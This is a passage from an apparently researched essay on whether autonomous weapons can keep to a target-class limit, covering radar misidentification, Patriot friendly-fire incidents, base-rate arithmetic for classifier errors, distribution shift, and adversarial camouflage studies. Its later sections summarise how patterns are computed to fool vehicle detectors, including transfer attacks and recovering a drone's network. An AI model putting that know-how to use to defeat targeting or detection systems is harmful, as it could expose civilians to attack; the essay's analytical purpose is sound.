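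Someone also has to decide what the software does when a radar signal matches two entries. In a system that warns pilots, it makes sense to report the more dangerous radar, since a missed warning could kill the pilot. If engineers reuse that rule in a weapon, the weapon will attack an airport radar whenever its signal also matches the entry for a more dangerous radar.

The scan pattern can help distinguish some civilian radars from military ones. A weather radar, for example, usually tilts its beam between rotations to examine the sky in layers. Ship-navigation radars are harder to tell apart, because a warship and a ferry may carry the same commercial model. Even a perfect library would identify only the radar, and the weapon would need other information to determine what kind of ship was carrying it.

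These overlaps matter only if the order names a narrower class than "radar emitters". An order that permits attacks on "radar emitters" also covers airport, weather and navigation radars, so the weapon can attack them without breaching it. An official who means "enemy air-defense radars" has to say so, and the weapon then needs a way to establish that a radar belongs to the enemy.

### The right class and the wrong target

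On March 24, 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16 fighter south of Najaf. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. The pilot fired an AGM-88, a missile that homes in on radar transmissions. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, which cites US Central Command, the missile damaged the battery's radar and there were no reports of American casualties.

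The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, counted this as one of three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in the war. Its report describes an aircraft firing on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile system's radar was tracking him but may not have known it was a Patriot.

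The target was an air-defense radar, the kind of emitter the missile was designed to hit, so a limit to that class would have allowed the attack. In the earlier notation, the Patriot radar was in *P* and *C* but outside *I*. The incident is evidence that an attack can hit the right class of target and still be a serious mistake. Because a person decided to fire, it doesn't show how well autonomous weapons select targets.

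A narrower class that named only the radar types Iraq used would have excluded the Patriot battery, if the equipment could reliably tell those radars from a Patriot's. It is unclear what the pilot's display showed. A narrower class also works only when the two sides have different radars, which Russia and Ukraine do not, since both inherited Soviet air-defense systems.

An earlier case shows how much the inference from class to enemy depends on the surroundings. Kozaryn (1996) reports in *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes* that two F-16 pilots fired anti-radiation missiles over southern Iraq after their warning gear indicated that Iraqi radar was tracking them. Pentagon officials said both had acted appropriately. In 1996, a radar that tracked an American jet over that area was very probably Iraqi. By late March 2003, American batteries had moved into Iraq, so the same inference was no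 longer safe. Moyes describes a profile as a bundle of assumptions about the outside world, and an assumption about who owns the radars can become false even if the radars themselves don't change.

Militaries use separate equipment to try to determine which side an aircraft belongs to. Identification-friend-or-foe systems send a coded query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it. The Defense Science Board found that the main American system of this kind "performed very poorly" in the 2003 Iraq war and that exercises had already exposed the problem.

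### Whether a better definition would close the gap

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an automobile, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart concludes that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". He later called this open texture.

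Hart writes that facts don't come already labeled, so in the penumbra "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". By "classifier" he meant a person, such as a judge. A drone's classifier also produces an answer for every debatable case, but by comparing a score with a threshold. If nobody thought about armored ambulances during the design, the classifier will still label them, without anyone having considered whether they should count as armored vehicles.

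A longer definition that lists ambulances, bank vehicles, bulldozers and wrecks would help people label images more consistently, help testers choose which objects to try, and let the official read what the class includes. But *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* gives two reasons why no list can be complete. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in an unexpected case before it arises. An official may want to destroy armored bulldozers that clear the way for an assault but never have considered one that is digging people out of a collapsed building.

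According to Hart, rule-makers who fix the meaning of a word in advance gain predictability, but they settle future cases "in the dark" and will include some that they would have wanted to exclude. He accepts that every legal system needs some rules that people can apply without asking an official. A commander also has good reason to want a predictable weapon. With a learned classifier, however, the commander accepts the same drawback and may not get the predictability, because a person can't read a trained network as they could a written definition, however rigid.

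The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his reply, in which a group of patriots wants to put a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck falls within the core meaning of "vehicle", but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose.

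The tank with the surrendering crew is the same kind of case. It is a clear example of an armored vehicle, so a better definition of "armored vehicle" would not exclude it. The official could add "unless the crew is surrendering" to the order, but the designers would then need to define surrender, collect examples of it and set another threshold. Hart similarly points out that rules for interpreting rules contain general words that themselves need interpretation.

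A better definition is therefore worth writing because it can reduce the number of debatable cases, but it can't supply a fact that the sensor doesn't measure or a purpose that the official never expressed.

### Classes that fit closely

The gap between profile and intention is much smaller for some targets. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that recognizes the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, and expects that few other objects would match. Each signature identifies one ship, so the people who load it into the weapon already know whose ship it is, but they still need to know whether the ship has surrendered since then.

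Incoming missiles suit a class limit even better. A defensive system can combine a missile's radar signature with its speed and direction, and few other objects fly that fast toward the place the system protects. A missile has no crew to surrender, and one heading for your ship almost certainly belongs to an enemy. The three questions therefore nearly always have the same answer, and a class limit comes close to expressing the commander's whole intention.

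But even this class depends on correct measurements and software. In the 2003 war, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. They also fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Coyle said it should have been able to distinguish relatively slow planes from fast rockets. The board found complex chains of failures and often too little data to identify exact causes, so it is unclear how much the profile itself contributed.

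A sensor can match a target category most closely when the target can't do its job without showing a feature that almost nothing else has. A ballistic missile has to follow a fast, arching path to reach its target. An air-defense radar has to transmit when it searches, but airport radars do too. An armored vehicle needs a heavy hull, a powerful engine and tracks or large wheels, but a bulldozer also has all of these.

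## How often a classifier takes the weapon outside its authorization

The number of wrong attacks depends on what is in the search area as well as on the classifier, because a drone can mistake a bulldozer for a tank only if it comes across one. If a test report gives a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, a commander can't tell from those rates alone what share of the attacks will be on armored vehicles.

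### The same drone on two roads

Suppose a drone examines *N* vehicles and attacks every one it labels "armored vehicle". Write *h* for its hit rate, *f* for its false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of the *N* vehicles that really are armored. There are *bN* armored vehicles, and the drone attacks *hbN* of them. There are (1 − *b*)*N* other vehicles, and it attacks *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Divide the correct attacks by all attacks, and *N* cancels:

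share of attacks that respect the limit = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Let *h* be 0.95 and *f* be 0.02, and suppose a drone runs the same software under the same order on two roads, each with 1,000 vehicles. On a road just behind the front, where half the vehicles are armored, it attacks 475 armored vehicles and 10 others, so about 2 percent of its attacks are breaches. On a highway where one vehicle in a hundred is armored, it attacks nine or ten armored vehicles and about 20 others, so 68 percent of its attacks are breaches.

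| Share of vehicles that are armored | Armored vehicles attacked, per 1,000 examined | Other vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 10% | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 5% | 48 | 19 | 29% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 95% |

The number of other vehicles attacked only doubles from the top row to the bottom, so the share of attacks that are breaches rises mostly because there are fewer armored vehicles to attack. At these rates, breaches outnumber correct attacks once the number of other vehicles per armored one exceeds the ratio of *h* to *f*, which is about 47.

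To get the highway back down to 2 percent with the same hit rate, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 5,000. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low, testers would need to show the classifier roughly 15,000 vehicles outside the class without a single false alarm.

Those 15,000 vehicles would also have to resemble the traffic on that highway. IDA, the US Institute for Defense Analyses, says that when machines that look for explosives in air cargo are tested, the test items must represent what the machines will meet in operation. A false-alarm rate is an average over the items the testers chose. A classifier with a 2 percent rate might almost never mistake a car for an armored vehicle but make that mistake with one bulldozer in three. Near a large construction site, its false-alarm rate would be much higher than 2 percent.

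The formula also counts only attacks outside the authorized class as errors. An attack on an armored ambulance counts as correct, so the share of attacks the commander would have wanted can be even lower.

### What happens over a whole search

US Air Force engineers worked on this problem more than twenty years ago, for munitions that would search a wide area by themselves. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) describes a munition that flies over an area, examines the objects below and dives at the first one it labels a target. An attack uses up the munition, so a false alarm early in the flight also prevents it from reaching the real target.

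Jacques summarizes the recognition software in a confusion matrix, a table with a column for each kind of object the munition may encounter and a row for each label the software can give. Each entry is the probability that the software gives that label to that kind of object. Every column adds up to 1 because the software gives every object a label. With only two kinds of object, targets and everything else, the matrix contains *h*, *f* and their complements. A larger matrix can have separate columns for objects such as buses and trucks, which lets analysts estimate how many of each the munition would attack.

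The matrix alone doesn't show how often the munition will make a mistake. For that, Jacques multiplies the false-alarm rate by the density of objects that could be confused with a target, written η (eta), in objects per square kilometer:

α = η*f*

This is the false target attack rate, the expected number of false attacks for each square kilometer searched. If the other objects are scattered at random, the chance of searching an area *A* without a false attack is e^(−α*A*). When there is one target somewhere in the area, and it is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that the munition gets to it before making a false attack is

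(1 − e^(−α*A*)) / (α*A*)

Suppose an area of 50 square kilometers, the size Jacques uses, contains one tank and about 50 other vehicles, or one other vehicle per square kilometer. With *f* at 0.02, α is 0.02 and α*A* is 1. The munition has a 63 percent chance of reaching the tank before it attacks something else. It then recognizes the tank 95 percent of the time, so it has a 60 percent chance of attacking the tank. The table repeats the calculation for lower and higher densities of other vehicles.

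| Other vehicles in the area | Attacks the tank | Attacks another vehicle | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 250 | 19% | 81% | Under 1% |

All of this assumes that the tank is there. If it has already left, the munition still has a 63 percent chance of attacking something when 50 other vehicles are present, and any attack will be a breach. A target-class limit is therefore weakest when the intelligence behind the mission is wrong.

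For a group of drones that keep searching after each attack, the expected number of breaches is *f* times the number of other vehicles they examine. That number doubles if they cover twice the area, or if they spend twice as long searching a busy road where new traffic keeps arriving. Limits on area, duration and the number of strikes, which can be enforced without recognizing targets, therefore restrict how many breaches can occur. They don't change the share of attacks that are breaches if the mix of vehicles stays the same.

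Jacques writes that earlier analyses had found that the false target attack rate was the most critical factor in the success of such munitions. He also stresses that the rate depends on the combination of target and terrain. It would be much lower for a weapon looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van near a highway intersection, so a manufacturer cannot give a single value of α that applies to every use of a weapon.

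### Why the best match may be a mistake

A designer could have the drone score every vehicle in the area and then attack the one with the highest score, instead of attacking the first vehicle above a threshold. This is safer if no truck ever scores as high as a typical tank. But each score reflects both real resemblance to a tank and error, so choosing the highest favors vehicles whose scores happen to be inflated by error. On a highway with hundreds of trucks and one tank, there are hundreds of chances for error to push a truck's score above the tank's.

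Suppose that tanks usually score about 0.95, and that one truck in 200 has something odd about it, such as a welded cage, that raises its score to 0.99. If the drone examines ten trucks, the chance that at least one is odd in this way is 5 percent. If it examines 400, the chance is 87 percent. The drone will attack such a truck even with a real tank in view, because the truck scores higher. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would exclude the tank and keep the truck. In a test, the same flaw would add only half a percentage point to the false-alarm rate.

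If the drone only ranked objects, it would pick whichever truck looked most like a tank in an area without tanks, so it also needs a minimum score.

### One mistake in many copies

Armies can send hundreds of drones with the same software, and copies of one network share its weaknesses. Jacques shows how to quantify part of this effect. His example has three kinds of non-target. The software mistakes the first for a target 5 percent of the time, the second 10 percent and the third 20 percent. The three kinds make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the non-targets, so the average false-alarm rate is 10 percent.

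Now one munition reports one of these objects as a target. The report is twice as likely to concern the third kind as the first, although the first is twice as common, because the software gets the third kind wrong so much more often. The chance that a second munition makes the same mistake about the same object is

(0.6 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.2²) / 0.1 = 0.145

or 14.5 percent instead of 10. This is a modest increase, but Jacques assumes that two munitions looking at the same kind of object err independently. Two copies of one network that see the same truck from the same side may agree much more often than that, and in the extreme case they always agree.

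Shared errors cause drones to mislabel the same vehicles, which weakens any rule that makes one drone confirm another's target, even though the average number of false labels doesn't rise. If two drones fly over 250 trucks with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, each will mislabel about five. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same truck about once in ten such missions. If their errors are fully shared, both will mislabel the same trucks every time, about five per mission. Jacques suggests having munitions approach from different directions or on offset paths, which gives each a different view, but they still use the same network.

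The errors may also cluster by region. If farmers in one district mostly drive a truck that the network mistakes for an armored vehicle, every drone sent there will tend to attack those trucks, while drones in the next district perform well. An average error rate of 2 percent across both districts could then match the rate in neither. Because the drones share software, an update can correct the mistake in all of them at once, but it can also introduce a new one just as widely.

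### When the conditions differ from the training data

The calculations so far change the traffic and leave *h* and *f* alone. In practice these rates move too, sometimes a great deal.

The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force program for recognizing missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article listed in a December news roundup by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the program. It first received data from a sensor used to search for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data.

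These figures deserve some caution because they come from spoken remarks, and Defense One cites no test report, number of images or definition of accuracy. The errors might have been missed missiles, which waste a munition, or false alarms, which cause breaches. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change lowered the accuracy. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but it credits the same interview, and Simpson was describing a test. The account does support the earlier point that a classifier can stay confident under new conditions even when it is mostly wrong.

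Project Maven is the Pentagon's main effort to find objects in military imagery with AI. According to widely repeated figures that York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, credits to Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. York doesn't say how many images were involved, who the soldiers were, or how they did in snow.

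Taken literally, the Maven figures are hit rates, which don't measure how often the software calls a truck a tank. The hit rate still affects the share of breaches. Suppose Maven's software had a false-alarm rate of 2 percent and worked on the highway where one vehicle in a hundred is armored. At a hit rate of 60 percent, 77 percent of the vehicles it called tanks would be something else. At 30 percent, that share would rise to 87 percent, because the software would find fewer tanks while making the same number of false alarms.

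An earlier Maven figure is closer to the share that a commander needs. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in drone video from Somalia were wrong. That was nearly a decade ago, and the software has since improved and spread. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven's current platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, but that count does not measure how many identifications were correct.

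Recent research on radar images is much better documented. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have mostly tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a US collection of images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now classify about 99 percent of those images correctly.

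*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a harder collection of radar images, taken by drone, of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain, from four heights and in two radio bands. When the researchers split the images at random, so that training and test conditions matched, the best of ten methods identified 96.4 percent of the vehicles. When they trained on sand and bare soil and tested in city, factory and woodland scenes, the ten methods scored between 12.9 and 33.6 percent. Changing the radio band lowered accuracy far less, and the best method still scored 89 percent.

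Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested what the networks had learned by blanking out the vehicle in every image and training a modern network on what was left. On MSTAR, with only a thin frame of ground showing around the edge, the network still named the vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On the newer collection, it was correct 63 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. In both collections, the network could usually identify the vehicle from the ground around it.

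This shortcut made the network less accurate in new terrain. After training on the simple scenes, it identified 96.8 percent of vehicles in held-back images from those scenes but only 22.8 percent in the new ones. When Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicles alone, with the ground blanked out, it scored 30.8 percent in the new scenes, so the background had been misleading it, but most of the loss remained. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better. With the vehicle removed, it scored higher than the first network on familiar ground, which suggests that it relied on the background even more.

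Viewing angle mattered almost as much. Shaya kept the amount of training data constant and varied how steeply the radar looked down. When trained on a single angle, the network identified more than 80 percent of vehicles at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly, as can a change in its configuration or materials. Images of the same vehicle then vary more, and different vehicles become harder to tell apart.

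The result most relevant to breaches concerns gaps in the training data. Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and of another ten types only at a different angle. When the two angles differed by 45 degrees, the network correctly identified 9 percent of the test images of those ten types and assigned about 90 percent to one of the 30 types it had been trained on at the test angle. It had no "unknown" output, and because it did reasonably well on the 30 familiar types, a user might not notice a problem.

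The 22.8 percent accuracy measures how often the network picked the correct vehicle type out of 40, so the other 77 percent of its answers are not necessarily breaches. A drone limited to armored vehicles doesn't breach that limit by mistaking one make of truck for another. All 40 types were civilian, so the tests don't measure how often a classifier labels a civilian truck as military. The tests also used radar, and cameras and heat sensors have different weaknesses. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint with three training runs per result, though his scores in new terrain fall within the range that *ATRNet-STAR* reports.

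The radar tests do change how far a commander can trust test figures for *h* and *f* away from the test site. Suppose unfamiliar terrain lowers the hit rate from 95 to 60 percent and raises the false-alarm rate from 2 to 10 percent. On the road where half the vehicles are armored, breaches rise from 2 to 14 percent of attacks. On the highway, they rise from 68 to 94 percent. A mission deep behind the front, where there are few armored vehicles, could easily also involve unfamiliar terrain, since the training images may come mostly from the battlefield.

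### What the threshold trades away

Raising the threshold of the hypothetical classifier described earlier from 0.5 to 0.9 cut its hit rate from 95 to 70 percent and its false-alarm rate from 12 to 2 percent. If it examines 1,000 vehicles and 100 are armored, the higher threshold lets 25 more armored vehicles escape and spares 90 unarmored ones. If 500 are armored, the same change lets 125 more armored vehicles escape and spares only 50 unarmored ones.

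On the first road, the higher threshold is better even if a breach is only a third as bad as a missed target. On the second, it is better only if a breach is at least two and a half times as bad. An engineer can calculate these ratios, but deciding how many escaped tanks are as bad as one destroyed civilian truck is a matter of policy. Anyone who sets one threshold for all missions makes that decision differently for each road, perhaps without intending to.

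Air Force researchers proposed adjusting the threshold to the mission. In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter derive measures of a munition's effectiveness among false targets, and write that the sensor's specification and intelligence on the enemy's forces can supply all the quantities needed. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, likewise takes the density of false targets from "readily available" intelligence. This may be optimistic where the false targets are civilian traffic. An intelligence officer may know how many tanks a brigade has, but the number of trucks on a road changes with the time of day, the harvest and whether people are fleeing.

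What the researchers optimize also matters. In Jacques's model, success means destroying the target, and a false attack reduces the chance of success only because it uses up a munition. He compares munitions that attack alone with pairs in which the second must confirm the first one's target. When false targets are common, confirmation raises the chance of success, in one case from 20 to 49 percent. When they are rare and the warheads are powerful, it lowers the chance slightly, from 72 to 70 percent, because the pair sometimes fails to agree on a real target. In that case, a planner who counted only destroyed targets would drop confirmation even though it prevents false attacks, while one who also counted the people in the wrongly attacked vehicles would probably keep it.

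### Whether soldiers would do worse

People misidentify targets too, and in combat they may be exhausted, frightened and short of time. A soldier who hesitates over a possible tank may die if it is one. A drone can let a doubtful target go at no risk to its owner, so an army could set the drone's threshold for firing higher than any soldier would accept. Even with the weaknesses described here, a classifier would quite possibly commit fewer breaches than the people it replaced.

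Some people who built these systems consider it obvious that a machine does no worse than a human. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who claimed that the machine "can't be worse than a human". This person had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 and later said, "An algorithm would never have taken that shot." One of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which destroyed a British Tornado jet, is a counterexample. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the British inquiry named the way Patriot classified targets among several causes. This single incident doesn't show whether machines or humans err more often.

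The right comparison for a classifier's error rate is still the human error rate. In a study of how the Air Force tests AI, the US National Academies expect users to judge AI systems against how well the work was done before AI. A classifier that is wrong 5 percent of the time would be an improvement if soldiers in the same situation were wrong 10 percent of the time.

The figures of 84 percent for soldiers and 60 percent for Maven leave out false alarms, so they don't show which would keep to a target-class limit better. Suppose the soldiers also called 5 percent of other vehicles tanks, while Maven did so for 1 percent. Where one vehicle in ten is a tank, 35 percent of the vehicles the soldiers called tanks would be something else, compared with 13 percent of Maven's. With these invented false-alarm rates, Maven would keep to the limit better even though it would miss more tanks.

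A fair test would show soldiers and the classifier the same vehicles, in the same proportions as on the mission, in terrain that the training data didn't include. It would record missed targets and false alarms, and compare false alarms at the same hit rate, since either side can avoid false alarms by rarely attacking. The soldiers would work under realistic stress and time pressure, with the options they have in the field, such as moving closer, asking an officer or holding fire. Combat records can't replace such a test because they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and seldom show how many vehicles soldiers looked at and correctly left alone.

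A classifier with a lower false-alarm rate than soldiers can still attack more vehicles by mistake if it examines more of them. An army that replaces a few patrols with hundreds of cheap drones may examine far more vehicles. If the drones' false-alarm rate is half that of the soldiers but they examine four times as many vehicles outside the target class, they will mistakenly attack twice as many.

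## Camouflage and decoys that change what the classifier sees

The error rates so far describe mistakes that a classifier makes when nobody is trying to fool it. In a war, the people whose vehicles a drone is targeting will also try to cause mistakes. They can do this by changing how objects on the ground look, without tampering with the drone, its software or the commander's order.

### Hiding, decoys and false members

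Deception can make the label *c*(*x*) fail to match the real object *y*(*x*) in three ways, which have very different results for a drone limited to armored vehicles.

| Deception | What the object is | What the label is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding: a pattern on a tank | Armored vehicle | Something else, or nothing | The drone misses a target |
| Decoy: an inflatable tank | Rubber and air | Armored vehicle | The drone wastes itself |
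| False member: a pattern on a bus | Protected or friendly vehicle | Armored vehicle | The drone attacks the bus |

An attack on a decoy is also technically a breach of the target-class limit, since an inflatable tank is not an armored vehicle. But nobody is inside the decoy, so any harm depends on where it stands. Hitting one in an empty field only wastes a munition, but the strike may harm a family if the decoy is beside their farmhouse.

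When the classifier mistakes a bus for an armored vehicle, the drone attacks the bus, and nothing in the authorization reveals the mistake. The order is valid, and the drone is inside its authorized area and two-hour window. Its log records an "armored vehicle" with a score of, say, 0.97, as it would for a real tank. An investigator who checks the log against the order will find full compliance. Only a stored image or the wreckage could show that the target was a bus.

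A deceiver can also make a protected vehicle a target by hiding its markings. If designers have programmed the weapon to spare vehicles that display a red cross, a pattern that keeps the software from recognizing the cross removes that protection from an ambulance.

Hiding a tank does not itself breach the target-class limit, but the munition keeps searching. In the earlier example of a search area with one tank and 50 other vehicles, camouflage that cut the classifier's chance of recognizing the tank from 95 to 30 percent would lower the chance of attacking the tank from 60 to 19 percent and raise the chance of attacking another vehicle from 38 to 55 percent.

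### How a pattern that fools a network is found

A program that computes adversarial camouflage works much like a training program, but it adjusts the camouflage pattern instead of the network. It calculates how the classifier's score would change if each part of the pattern were slightly lighter, darker or a different color, makes the changes that move the score in the desired direction, and repeats.

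A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next, when the camera has moved or the sun has gone in. The program therefore places the pattern on a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and simulates many views of it. If *T* is the pattern and *v* a view, with its own angle, distance and light, the program looks for

the *T* that minimizes the average of *s*(*T*, *v*) over all views *v*

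where *s* is the network's score for the class. To create a false member, a deceiver would instead look for a pattern that raises the score for the wrong class.

It is hard to make one pattern that works from many views. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested printable decals on 24 simulated overhead pictures, using a network that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. Decals computed separately for each picture defeated the network every time, while a single decal for all vehicles and views defeated it in 42 percent of the pictures.

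An enemy may not have the weapon's network. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the usual workaround, a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes a pattern against one model and uses it on another. Transfer can work because networks trained on similar pictures for similar tasks tend to rely on similar features. In their experiment, Geirhos and colleagues found the same overlap in networks' ordinary mistakes. If two networks both recognize a car mainly by its windows and the edge of its roof, a pattern that breaks up those features may defeat both.

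The enemy may also recover the network itself from a crashed drone. The computer in the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. Anyone who recovers such a computer could use it to design a pattern that fools the network, which later drones will also use. Results for attacks on a known model are therefore relevant to weapons that carry their classifier into enemy territory, even if the classifier starts out secret.

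### What the recent experiments found

In August 2025, Liang, Liang and colleagues reported one of the strongest results in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*. They used 20,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, to compute a camouflage pattern for an Audi that would defeat the object detector YOLOv3. They then moved a simulated camera all the way around the car in steps of two degrees, at eight elevations from ground level to 60 degrees. The detector's average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when it misses objects or reports false ones, was 90 for the plain car and 2 for the camouflaged one.

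The same pattern lowered the scores of five other detectors from 90–98 on the plain car to 6–28. The team also printed the pattern for a 1:24 scale model, where it worked less well than in simulation, particularly from low angles. They had attributed a similar weakness in the simulator to uncovered parts, such as the tires, that still let the detector recognize the car.

In March 2026, Lou, Liang and colleagues retested that method in *R-PGA* alongside a new one of their own. They put each pattern on a 1:24 model Audi and took about 1,200 photographs per method from 20 to 50 centimeters away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 meters at full size. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision on the same scale of 0 to 100.

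| Pattern on the model car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 64 | 23 | 82 | 56 |
| Lou and colleagues' method | 30 | 18 | 36 | 28 |

The older pattern worked well in normal light but hardly at all in low light. The two papers share three authors, so the re-test probably wasn't meant to discredit the older pattern, although a new method looks better beside a weak older one.

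The pattern from Lou and colleagues also transferred poorly to DINO and GLIP, two large detection models. In simulation, DINO's score fell from 90 to 74 and GLIP's from 94 to 67. The paper says the pattern compromises even the most advanced systems, which seems too strong because both models still scored well. A weapon that can run a large model might be harder to fool with a pattern computed on a small one, but small drones have limited computing power.

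*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which had funding from the US Army Research Laboratory, presents software that edits real photographs so that a vehicle looks like its surroundings or like something common in the scene, such as grass. On aerial images from New Zealand, the edits lowered a known detector's score from 98 to an average of 23. Edits computed against that detector also lowered the scores of three others from between 95 and 98 to between 19 and 34. When asked whether a vehicle was present, a multimodal language model was correct 96 percent of the time before the edits and 11 percent after.

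The software behind these large effects makes a new edit for each photograph, an advantage that a painted vehicle doesn't have. The gap that Shrestha and colleagues found between decals for one picture and decals for all pictures suggests that a fixed paint job would do worse. Fang and colleagues did run a physical test, projecting their patterns onto 3D-printed models, and the detector's confidence clearly fell. They acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint.

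The results are weakest for vehicles seen from above, the view that matters most to a searching drone. Shrestha and colleagues simulated two-meter decals on the roofs and cargo beds of civilian vehicles and compared each computed decal with an ordinary printed design of the same size. Against four detectors, the computed decals caused failures 3 to 7 percent of the time, compared with 1 to 5 percent for the ordinary design. The computed pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points.

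Decals did better against some networks that mark vehicles pixel by pixel, but only from close range. Against one such network, their success rate in near-vertical views fell from 69 percent at altitudes of 19 to 30 meters to 4 percent at 50 to 63 meters, as the camera could no longer resolve the fine detail.

The team then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast vehicles and photographed them with and without it. None of the 21 pairs within the simulated altitude range fooled the detector. With no successes in *n* trials, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is

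1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which for 21 trials is 13.3 percent. The simulated rate was 12.1 percent, so the test can't tell whether the decal stopped working when it was printed or whether the sample was too small to show that it worked. The only success in the session came from closer in, outside that range.

### What the experiments leave untested

These four studies used camera images of civilian vehicles or models of them. None tested a full-size military vehicle, an infrared or radar sensor, or the software of a fielded weapon. Their physical tests were at small scale, where dust, mud and the finish of real paint hardly matter.

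In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed camouflage that can be printed flat and applied to real vehicles, and they report that it worked well in the physical world. In their review, Shrestha and colleagues describe one team that fooled an overhead detector with patches placed on and near cars. Two other teams found that overhead attacks were much less effective in the physical world than on a computer, so it is unclear how well such patterns work on real vehicles seen from the air.

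Changing the sensor doesn't end the problem either. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) applies the same idea to heat cameras. It also describes attacks on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, including one that used 3D-printed shapes as obstacles.

Almost all of this research measures how well attacks hide objects. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, distinguishes attacks that hide an object from those that make one appear or produce a specific wrong label. Yan and Yin define an untargeted attack as one that succeeds when *f*(*x*′), the network's output for the altered image, is anything but the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only when *f*(*x*′) is the label the attacker chose. Making a tank register as anything except an armored vehicle is an untargeted attack, while making a bus register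 as an armored vehicle is a targeted one. Success rates for hiding therefore can't be used to estimate how easily someone could create a false member of the target class.

None of the vehicle studies tried to make a classifier mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. Liang and colleagues and Lou and colleagues used detectors trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with categories for cars, trucks and buses but not tanks, so the detectors could not label anything a tank. The closest result is a secondary finding from Shrestha and colleagues, which concerns background such as roads and roofs. In simulation, one version of their decal, designed to make a network mislabel every pixel, raised the share of background classified as vehicle from 0.2 to 0.7 percent.

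Research on camouflage for people also measures how well it hides them. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing meant to keep drones from recognizing people. In simulation, it defeated the known detector 93 percent of the time and seven others between 40 and 96 percent of the time. They count it as a success when the detector labels a person as anything else. Such clothing could make a weapon more dangerous if the weapon is supposed to hold fire when its software detects people near a target.

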